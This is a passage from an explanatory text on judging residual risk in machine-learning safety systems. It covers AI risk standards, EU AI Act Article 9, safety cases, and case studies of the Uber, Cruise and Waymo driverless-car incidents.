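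The profile is for infrastructure operators, so it would probably be more relevant to a city's driverless buses than to a private car. Sheh and Stanley promise rigorous testing and measurable steps but don't mention limits on risk. They also want AI and infrastructure to share definitions of key terms, and residual risk would be a good term to start with. When NIST last changed its overview page, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September 2026, the page still listed the profile as a concept note.

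### ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, adapts ISO 31000, ISO's general guidance on risk management, to AI and keeps the same process. The organisation sets the scope and the criteria for judging risks. It then identifies the risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, and compares them with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the organisation chooses a treatment, carries it out, checks whether it worked, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If not, it treats the risk again. Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping go on throughout.

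The process is sensible, but it depends on what the organisation wants to protect. ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which the organisation sets for itself. Under this definition, a recall is a risk to a carmaker, but an injury to a pedestrian is a risk only if the company counts pedestrians' safety among its objectives or expects the injury to lose it money or damage its reputation. ISO/IEC 23894 partly corrects for this. It recommends that organisations assess the consequences for individuals and for society separately from those for the business.

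ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements that a company can be certified as meeting. They cover its *management system*, the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to direct its work on AI. The company has to assess its AI risks, plan how to treat them, and have designated managers approve both the plan and the residual risks. Without such a rule, a company can end up accepting a risk that no manager has reviewed, such as when an engineer knows that the network misses people in dark coats but is never asked about it.

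The auditors who issue the certificate check that the procedures exist and that people follow them, but they don't measure how well the detector works. Two suppliers could both hold the certificate even if the designated manager at one approved a detector that misses 2% of pedestrians and the manager at the other approved one that misses 20%. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, therefore doesn't allow companies to put the certification mark on a product. The certificate is still somewhat useful to a carmaker choosing between the two suppliers, because each should have a record of what its manager approved, and the carmaker can ask to see it.

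### Article 9 of the EU's AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to carry out risk management. Both the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system must be acceptable.

A system can meet either condition without meeting the other. Suppose a carmaker accepts at most one injury per 10 million kilometres, and its system has 40 hazards that each cause one injury per 100 million. Each hazard is at a tenth of the limit, but together they reach four times the limit. Conversely, an AEB may be very safe overall and still miss most people in dark coats, and a good average would not make that hazard acceptable under Article 9.

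The Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Its order of measures is close to the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add measures to control the risks that remain.
3. Give the organisations that use the system the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

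"Technically feasible" sounds stricter than the ALARP rationale, which takes cost into account. Taken literally, it would require a provider to use the best camera in existence, whatever it cost. But another paragraph limits Article 9 to risks that design, development or technical information can *reasonably* reduce, so providers can probably give some weight to cost, though it isn't clear how much.

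The wording also doesn't specify who must find the risk acceptable. In practice the provider decides, and in some cases an outside body checks the documents. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Acceptable Misalignment* that the Act doesn't fully settle the principles for that judgement either. It does require providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined beforehand, so they can't choose a threshold to fit the results.

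For some products the Act works only through other laws. In the 2024 text, Article 9 applies directly to AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, if the product needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. Cars, aircraft and trains are on a separate list, for which the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new AI rules under the sector's own laws. Until it does, Article 9 places no direct duty on the maker of an AEB detector. The Act does apply directly to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, so Article 9 could cover a learned controller for traffic lights.

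*The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed even the direct duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, which includes traffic management, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, likewise gives 2028 as the expected year for the Act to take full effect.

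Much will depend on the European standards that spell out the Act's requirements. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a "harmonised" standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced the first of these, EN 18286 on quality management, on 19 October 2026. At that point there was no harmonised standard for Article 9. The one in preparation, prEN 18228 on risk management, was still a draft.

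The people who write that standard will influence what thousands of companies treat as an acceptable risk, so the public has an interest in how they draft it. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the drafting more transparent.

### Weighing risk against benefit in medicine

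Makers of medical devices have had a standard for judging residual risk, ISO 14971, since 2000. The current edition, from 2019, requires top management to set a policy for which risks are acceptable. The team turns the policy into criteria, analyses the risks, controls them in the same order as in Guide 51, and then evaluates the risk that remains.

If a residual risk doesn't meet the criteria for acceptable risk and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer can assess whether the device's medical benefit outweighs that risk. If it doesn't, the manufacturer has to change the device or its intended use, or abandon the device. The manufacturer also weighs the overall residual risk against the benefit.

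The same network, with the same error rate, can pose an acceptable residual risk in one hospital and an unacceptable one in another. Suppose a network checks brain scans for signs of a stroke and alerts a specialist. In a hospital with no specialist on site at night, faster treatment spares 20 of every 1,000 stroke patients a lasting disability. Another five end up worse off because the network misses the stroke and the doctor on duty relies on the result and waits. The residual risk is acceptable there because the benefit outweighs the harm. In a hospital where specialists already read every scan within minutes, the network might spare only two patients in every 1,000, and it could still harm five if the specialists start leaving scans without an alert until last. That risk is not acceptable.

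In 2023 BSI and AAMI, a US association for medical technology, published BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. It keeps the ISO 14971 process and adds examples of hazards that a manufacturer new to machine learning might overlook, such as biased data, users who trust the output too much, and systems that keep learning after release. The guide doesn't specify how accurate a network has to be.

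A manufacturer whose device also comes under the AI Act may combine the two risk-management procedures. The tests of acceptability are harder to combine, because Article 9 doesn't mention benefit. If the stroke network misses some patients and no feasible change would help, ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer cite the 20 patients it spares as a benefit. The manufacturer would presumably make the same argument under Article 9, but the text doesn't guarantee that an authority will accept it.

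Weighing risk against benefit is easiest to defend when both fall on the same person. The network may harm a stroke patient, but that same patient was more likely to benefit from it. More sensitive AEB mostly benefits pedestrians, while the people it endangers are mostly in the car behind.

### The AEB detector under NIST and ISO 21448

Here is how the same detector fares under the NIST framework and under the car industry's SOTIF standard:

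| | NIST framework | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | The AI system in its setting, together with the organisation responsible for it | The braking function of the whole car, including its sensors and foreseeable misuse by the driver |
| Kinds of harm | Harm to people, groups, organisations, society and the environment, such as injuries, leaked recordings, or worse detection of some groups | Injury to people |
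| Who sets the threshold | The organisation, within the law and the norms of its sector | The carmaker, which has to give a rationale, such as a positive risk balance |
| Evidence required | Documented tests in conditions like those of use, known limits, and a residual risk within the tolerance; the measures may be qualitative | Analysis of insufficiencies and triggering conditions, tests of known hazardous scenarios, and an argument that the risk from unknown ones is acceptable |
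| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary in itself, though a contract or a regulator can require it |

The carmaker can use both. NIST tells organisations to use their sector's risk criteria where these exist, so the team can enter its SOTIF acceptance criterion as the risk tolerance for injuries under MAP 1.5. The test drives supply much of the evidence for MEASURE 2.6. NIST also wants a human baseline for systems that assist or replace people, and warns that such a baseline is hard to establish. For needless braking, the team already has this baseline in the statistics on rear-end collisions.

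The team would have to do new work on the harms that ISO 21448 leaves out. For example, it would need to decide how long to keep recordings of people in the street, and accident statistics will not help it decide. The carmaker has to define a reasonable tolerance for such harms itself, and little prevents it from choosing a convenient one.

### Documenting risk and limiting it

A safety engineer might object that these rules produce documents about risk without limiting the risk itself. A carmaker can identify the danger to pedestrians at dusk, record it, have a manager approve it and pass an audit, all without making the car any better at detecting pedestrians. The documents may even increase the risk if managers treat a signed form as evidence of safety.

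The objection is largely right about the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. NIST concedes that where people can't settle how much risk to tolerate, a risk-management framework may not yet be readily applicable. The objection applies less to Article 9, because an authority can, at least in principle, reject the provider's judgement. But without a threshold or a harmonised standard, the authority will find it hard to prove that a particular miss rate is unacceptable.

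Engineering standards are open to some of the same criticism, since neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800 sets a numerical limit. But a SOTIF team has to state a criterion for each hazard that remains in its analysis and argue from evidence that the car meets it. If the criterion is one injury per 10 million kilometres, an outsider can check the argument and may find it wrong. It is much harder to show that a company has exceeded a tolerance it describes only as "low".

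Defenders of the broader frameworks can reply that they deal with harms and duties that engineering standards omit. Suppose a network misses 2% of adults and 6% of children, and children make up a tenth of the pedestrians. The average is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 6\% = 2.4\%,$$

which looks fine if the requirement is 3%. Under MEASURE 2.11, on fairness and bias, a team would have reason to compare the groups. Article 9 also requires providers to consider whether their system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. A good SOTIF team might find the problem as well, but only if somebody had thought to test children separately.

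The NIST framework also covers organisational duties, including how to respond when a supplier's data or pre-trained model is faulty, who has the authority to switch a system off, and how people outside the company can report a problem. An STPA of the development organisation could uncover gaps in these duties, but ISO 21448 doesn't require one.

This reply shows that the broader frameworks are useful, but it doesn't answer the objection. Comparing children with adults shows that the network misses children three times as often, but someone still has to decide whether 6% is too many. For physical injuries, the NIST framework is probably best used to find out whose risk the team has forgotten, and then to set a SOTIF-style criterion for those people.

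### Who bears the risk

Van Lier and colleagues argue that a residual risk is acceptable only if it is limited, someone can justify it publicly, and the assessment remains open to revision, so the amount of risk can't settle the question by itself. They are writing about robots that keep learning new skills after release, which makes their behaviour hard to foresee, but the argument also applies to simpler systems.

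To judge whether a risk is limited, they consider its likelihood and severity, how many people it affects, how vulnerable those people are, and whether the harm is reversible. Whether the risk is justified depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or redress. They borrow the philosopher Behnam Taebi's distinction between a technology that people accept and one that is ethically acceptable. People may put up with a technology because they know too little about it or have no realistic alternative.

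Suppose the maker of the AEB car gives in to drivers' complaints and makes the network less sensitive. Needless braking then injures four fewer people a year, but missed pedestrians account for three more injuries. Because there is one fewer injury overall, a test based on total risk, such as GAMAB, would favour the change. The carmaker's customers get a smoother ride and the drivers behind them are safer, but pedestrians are worse off. They had no say in the change and can't refuse to share the road with the car, whereas its driver chose it and may have read the page in the manual about poor detection at dusk.

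Van Lier and colleagues don't explain how to tell when such a trade is fair. They also write that a low probability does not make an irreversible harm acceptable. Taken strictly, this would rule out every car, with or without AEB, since any car might kill someone. They require that risks be reduced "as far as reasonably possible", so the carmaker must still decide how much effort is reasonable, as under ALARP.

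The carmaker could publish its acceptance criterion and the network's miss rates for different road users and light levels. It could also involve groups that represent pedestrians before it changes the network's sensitivity. The NIST framework already provides for feedback from people outside the development team (GOVERN 5.1) and a way for affected communities to report problems (MEASURE 3.3). A company that took both seriously would hear from some people who never contact its complaints department, though a pedestrian whom the car narrowly missed may not know which carmaker to write to.

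Van Lier and colleagues' third condition is that the assessment stay open to revision, because surroundings change. They give the example of playground equipment that has burned children as temperatures rise. For the AEB car, the change might be a fashion for black winter coats, and the carmaker would learn of it only from cars it had already sold.

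## Safety cases and the revision of risk estimates after release

Before it sells the AEB car, the carmaker has a hazard analysis, safety measures and test results, but none of these alone shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. A *safety case* combines them into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument depends on assumptions about roads, drivers and the network. Some of these will prove wrong once customers drive the car, so the carmaker has to keep comparing its risk estimate with what happens on the road.

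### From evidence to a claim

Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. An operator had to explain why its own platform was safe, not just follow a list of rules. A safety case starts from a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. Evidence such as a 300,000 km test drive without needless braking supports a claim about customers' risk only if the team can also argue that the test resembled customers' driving.

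Researchers at the University of York published a method for the part of the case that concerns a learned component. It is called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), dates from 2021, and has six stages. For the AEB detector they would go roughly like this:

1. Scoping: the team states what the car requires of the detector, and on which roads.
2. Requirements: it turns this into measurable performance and robustness, such as a limit on runs of missed pedestrians at each light level.
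3. Data: it argues that the recordings are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and sets some aside that the developers never see.
4. Learning: it records how it trained and chose the network, and why.
5. Verification: people independent of the developers test the network on the recordings set aside.
6. Deployment: the team shows that the network still meets its requirements inside the car, with the real camera and tracker, and that the car copes with its mistakes.

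Each of the six AMLAS stages has a template for its part of the safety argument. Together, the stages require 34 items of evidence and argument, which is a lot of documentation for one network. Borg and colleagues completed all six stages for SMIRK, the simulated braking system, and published the safety case with the software. They stress that SMIRK should not be used in a real vehicle.

AMLAS takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given. If the hazard analysis omitted pedestrians who cross away from junctions, a team could complete every stage and still release a car that does not account for them. The method is also designed for networks trained before release on labelled examples, so it suits a pedestrian detector better than a drone that learns by trial and error.

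UL 4600, a standard that the US organisation UL first published in 2020, covers whole vehicles that drive without human supervision. It therefore doesn't apply to AEB, but it would apply to a driverless delivery van, and an AMLAS argument could form one branch of the van's safety case. The standard contains long lists of topics that the safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but it sets no miss rates and prescribes no particular road test. It also requires *safety performance indicators*, which are measurements with a threshold, each tied to a claim in the case. For example, if the claim is that the van's network misses at most one pedestrian in 100,000 approaches, and the fleet records three misses in 100,000, the claim is in doubt even if nobody was hurt.

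### The top of an argument for the AEB car

Suppose the carmaker's main claim is that the car's emergency braking poses no unreasonable risk in the countries and conditions for which it sells the car. The level below might look like this:

| Claim | Support | Where doubt enters |
|---|---|---|
| The team has found the important hazards and their causes | SOTIF search, STPA, FMEA of the training pipeline | Nobody can show that the list of triggering conditions is complete |
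| The requirements on the network are strict enough | Stopping distances, limits on runs of misses | The calculation assumes good tyres and a dry road |
| The network meets them | Independent tests at each distance and light level | The annotators of the test images may have overlooked the same dark figures |
| Other measures catch enough of the remaining misses | Radar braking, tested with the network's detections deleted | The radar may be weak on the same pedestrians |
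| Needless braking stays below its limit | 300,000 km without an event | The cars drove in summer |
| The carmaker will notice if any of this stops being true | Recordings from customers' cars | A driver who brakes in time rarely reports the network's miss |

If the team is 95% sure of each of the six claims and the doubts are independent, it can be only about 74% sure that all six are true, because $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$. This figure is rough, since the doubts are probably not independent and a failed claim doesn't always make the car dangerous. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined published formulas for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that they can give implausible results. Writing each doubt next to its claim seems more useful than multiplying probabilities, because someone can then test the doubt, for example by driving the car in snow.

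### What ISO 21448 requires at release and afterwards

Clause 12 of ISO 21448 governs the release decision. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the organisation reviews the results of all earlier activities and argues that it has achieved the safety of the intended functionality. This argument is the basis for a recommendation on release. Clause 13 requires a process for monitoring the function in the field, which includes checking whether the estimate of residual risk made at release was accurate.

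A fleet gathers evidence far faster than test drivers can. If the carmaker sells 200,000 cars and each covers 12,000 km a year, the fleet covers 200 million km a month and takes a little over an hour to match the 300,000 km of the test drive.

Suppose the carmaker had estimated one injury from needless braking per 20 million km, half the accepted rate. It would then expect ten injuries a month. If it learns of 18 in the first month, the reported count is still below the 20 that the criterion allows. But if the estimate were right, the probability of 18 or more would be only about 1.4%, so the estimate is probably wrong and the team should find out why. If only half the injuries are reported to the carmaker, the true number is about 36, well above the limit.

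The carmaker needs the recordings of drivers braking hard to find pedestrians the system missed, and even these won't reveal every kind of problem. In May 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the cars could detect a lane that might be too flooded to drive through and slow down without stopping. A team that monitored only missed detections would have counted these encounters as successes.

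When the carmaker finds a new hazard, it has to repeat the analysis and may have to restrict the function meanwhile. It also has to check that the repair worked, which is important in the Waymo case below.

### Releasing a retrained network

Retraining replaces the component that much of the safety case is about. The old network's test results no longer apply, though the stopping-distance calculation is still valid. The claim about radar braking also needs review, even though the radar hasn't changed, because how much radar braking reduces risk depends on which pedestrians the network misses, and the new network may miss different ones.

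Repeating the road test for every version would take too long, so a carmaker might first run the new network in *shadow mode*. The network processes the camera images in customers' cars but can't apply the brakes, so its false alarms can't injure passengers. If 2,000 cars each drove 33 km a day, they would cover 300,000 km in less than five days, and the team could count how often the new network would have braked needlessly. The team could also inspect every scene in which the old network found a pedestrian and the new one didn't. This comparison would not reveal pedestrians whom both networks miss.

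The carmaker can then release the network to a small part of the fleet, watch the safety performance indicators, and keep the previous version ready. A limited release exposes fewer people to a mistake. But some road users take part in a trial they know nothing about, which is a good reason to test as much as possible in shadow mode.

### Tempe, 2018

Anyone who knows how an accident happened can think of a question that would have prevented it if asked earlier. So it is fairer to judge a hazard analysis by whether it would have led the analysts to ask that question about any car of the same type before they knew it mattered.

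On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 mph, the car was then about 110 metres away from her. With the braking figures used for the AEB car, it could have stopped in 34 metres.

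The software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response for one second, as designed, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The human operator was looking at a phone. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself, and some months earlier it had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system active, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them.

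The specification was the gap, because it left out people who cross where they shouldn't. A SOTIF analysis should have caught that, since people do this every day, and it would also have treated an inattentive operator as foreseeable misuse. The SOTIF standard had not yet been published, but STPA was available. An analyst using STPA has to consider what happens if braking comes too late, and a deliberate one-second delay is an obvious cause of late braking. An analyst would have needed detailed knowledge of the tracking software to find that it discarded positions, so calling that flaw obvious would be hindsight.

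According to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving unit had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan at the time of the accident. The accident is therefore weak evidence about which method is better, and mostly shows what can happen when a company has no organised process for assessing risk.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car out of traffic, which dragged her about six metres. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for the company, found that one of the car's cameras still captured her legs while the software was no longer tracking her.

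Only in hindsight would one expect an analyst to have listed a pedestrian thrown from one car under another, but a person can end up under a car in many ways, and the car must not move in any of them. An analyst using STPA can easily find this hazard by treating "start moving" as a control action and asking when it would be dangerous. A SOTIF team could also find it, as a gap in the specification of what the car does after a collision. However, the team might end its analysis at the collision, because the causal chain runs from a triggering condition to harm, and by then harm has already occurred.

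Test driving was unlikely to show whether a fleet had this problem. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet with the problem would have a 15% to 83% chance of completing a 30-million-kilometre (19-million-mile) test without such a collision.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Accident reports are the regulator's feedback in the control structure above the vehicle, so a regulator that doesn't know about the dragging will investigate the wrong hazard.

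### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm extended. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained why its cars sometimes stopped for these buses and then drove on. The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove past the extended arm.

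The feature was already in the software and had caused no known harm of this kind until another part changed. The missing step was therefore an analysis of that change. A test that checked only whether the car stopped for a school bus would not have revealed the problem, because the cars did stop or slow down. The test would have had to continue until the bus retracted its arm.

At first, field monitoring worked fairly well. Waymo's own monitoring detected an event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and all 3,067 affected cars had new software by 17 November. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December and reported 12 citations and no collisions.

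The NTSB describes another case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

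The recall had repaired only one of the causes of an unsafe control action. An STPA analyst would write the action down as "the car moves off while a school bus has its stop arm extended" and then look for every way it could happen, including a wrong prediction, a failure to recognise the lights, and a wrong answer from a human. SOTIF would also have led a team to ask about school buses, a known scenario on American roads, but a team that searches mainly for conditions that defeat the sensors could miss both the conflict between two features and the remote assistant in Michigan. Some hindsight is unavoidable here, but a company that designs a question for remote assistants can be expected to ask what happens when they answer it wrongly.

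On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and lists 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin figure is probably too low by now, because Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, had already quoted it in a message asking whether Waymo planned a recall. She also asked whether Waymo would stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the school district had requested. This would have suspended service for a few hours a day and removed most of the exposure while engineers looked for the remaining causes.

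Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging but limited evidence, because somebody has to notice a violation and issue a citation, and schools close for much of the summer. The number of encounters with stopped school buses would be more informative, and NHTSA asked for this figure for each car in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). If the fleet had met 3,000 stopped school buses since March and passed none illegally, Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that its cars now illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000.

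The NTSB is also investigating. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months from the start of the investigation in early 2026.

### How the fleet compares with human drivers

The same company has the best published safety record of any driverless fleet. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with the number that average drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

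| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the published differences and percentages. The intervals treat each Waymo count as a Poisson variable and the benchmark as exact, so they account for random variation in those counts but not for errors in the comparison.

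The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. For crashes with any injury, Waymo raises the human drivers' figure to allow for the 32% that drivers don't report. It makes no such correction for serious-injury and airbag crashes, which if anything favours the human drivers. The benchmark doesn't adjust for the time of day. It also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is easier to beat than a benchmark of sober drivers in new cars would be.

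*Rise of the machines* (Teoh et al., 2026), an independent study, found a smaller reduction, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Applying the same rough method to the study's 64 driverless crashes gives an interval of 60% to 76% for the reduction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published by IIHS, the insurers' institute that carried out the study, reports a crash rate 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin result means very little because it covers only 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, and average human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance.

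Some of the reduction in injuries has nothing to do with driving skill, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) examined crash reports from all the US operators that have to file them and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more serious crashes, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers, and Jang attributes about 42% of that gap to empty cars. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injuries did. This answers the main concern well, though occupancy could still account for part of the injury figures.

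The advantage also depends on the type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) found no type in which Waymo did significantly worse than the human benchmark over its first 56.7 million miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark (interval 87% to 99%). In the June 2026 data, rear-end injury crashes were only 48% below the benchmark.

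Deaths are still too rare to compare with the rate for human drivers. Waymo's fleet has driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that distance is enough only if nobody dies. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it hasn't driven far enough to do so.

### What an average leaves out

None of these figures includes the school bus incidents, because no collision resulted. Even five more injury crashes would have reduced the 82.1% in the table only to 81.6%, which is well within the interval. The totals also combine every software version since the service began, so two months of poor performance by one release would be hard to detect among years of data from others.

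Betschinske and colleagues distinguish *macroscopic risk*, the average risk that a system poses to society, from *microscopic risk*, the risk in a single scenario, and argue that developers must consider both. Waymo's vehicles can pose a very low macroscopic risk while a child at a particular bus stop faces a risk that the company could remove.

Human drivers pass school buses too. In the Austin incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus, and Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. The comparison is relevant to whether children are safer overall, but it doesn't make the risk reasonable. A human driver who misjudges a bus may get a ticket, whereas a software flaw can repeat the mistake in 3,000 cars until engineers remove it. Removing the flaw is a small burden compared with the harm it could cause. Waymo itself says that the crash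 comparison isn't meant to establish what is safe enough, and that its safety case does this before each release.

Driving near schools needs its own risk estimate. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck and injured a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. Waymo's data include seven injury crashes with pedestrians where the benchmark predicts 93, but these totals don't show the risk near schools. To find out whether its cars are safe enough around children, Waymo would have to count how often they pass schools at the start and end of the school day, and compare their crash rate on those trips with that of human drivers who know the street.

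### Confirmation bias and its remedies

People who write safety cases usually want the product released, and they tend to look for evidence that it is safe. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that its safety case was full of errors and had left about 40% of the hazards open. The people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years.

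In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson makes the general criticism that an engineer who sets out to show that a system is safe will find support for that conclusion. She wants analysts to try to show that it is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis. For the AEB car, this would mean testing at dusk with a pedestrian in a dark coat near a hedge, rather than collecting test drives without incident.

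The criticism applies more to how people write safety cases than to the format. The faults in the Nimrod safety case were easier to establish because somebody had written the argument down. Without a safety case, people would still have made the same assumption, but it would have been unwritten and no reviewer could have found it.

UL 4600's remedy is independent assessment. An assessor has less reason to favor the design, but the company seeking approval usually pays the assessor and provides most of the documents the assessor sees. In 2015, John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University proposed changing the argument itself, using a method called *eliminative argumentation*. A team using this method lists *defeaters*, or reasons a claim might be false, and becomes more confident only as it rules them out. For the claim about radar braking, one defeater would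 be that the radar misses the same pedestrians as the network. A thousand successful tests with pedestrians the radar detects easily would not rule it out.

There is little experimental evidence that such methods reduce bias. A team could list only the defeaters it already knows how to answer, and the result would look more rigorous than an ordinary safety case. It would probably help if people who had no part in the design wrote the list and could see the recordings from the road.
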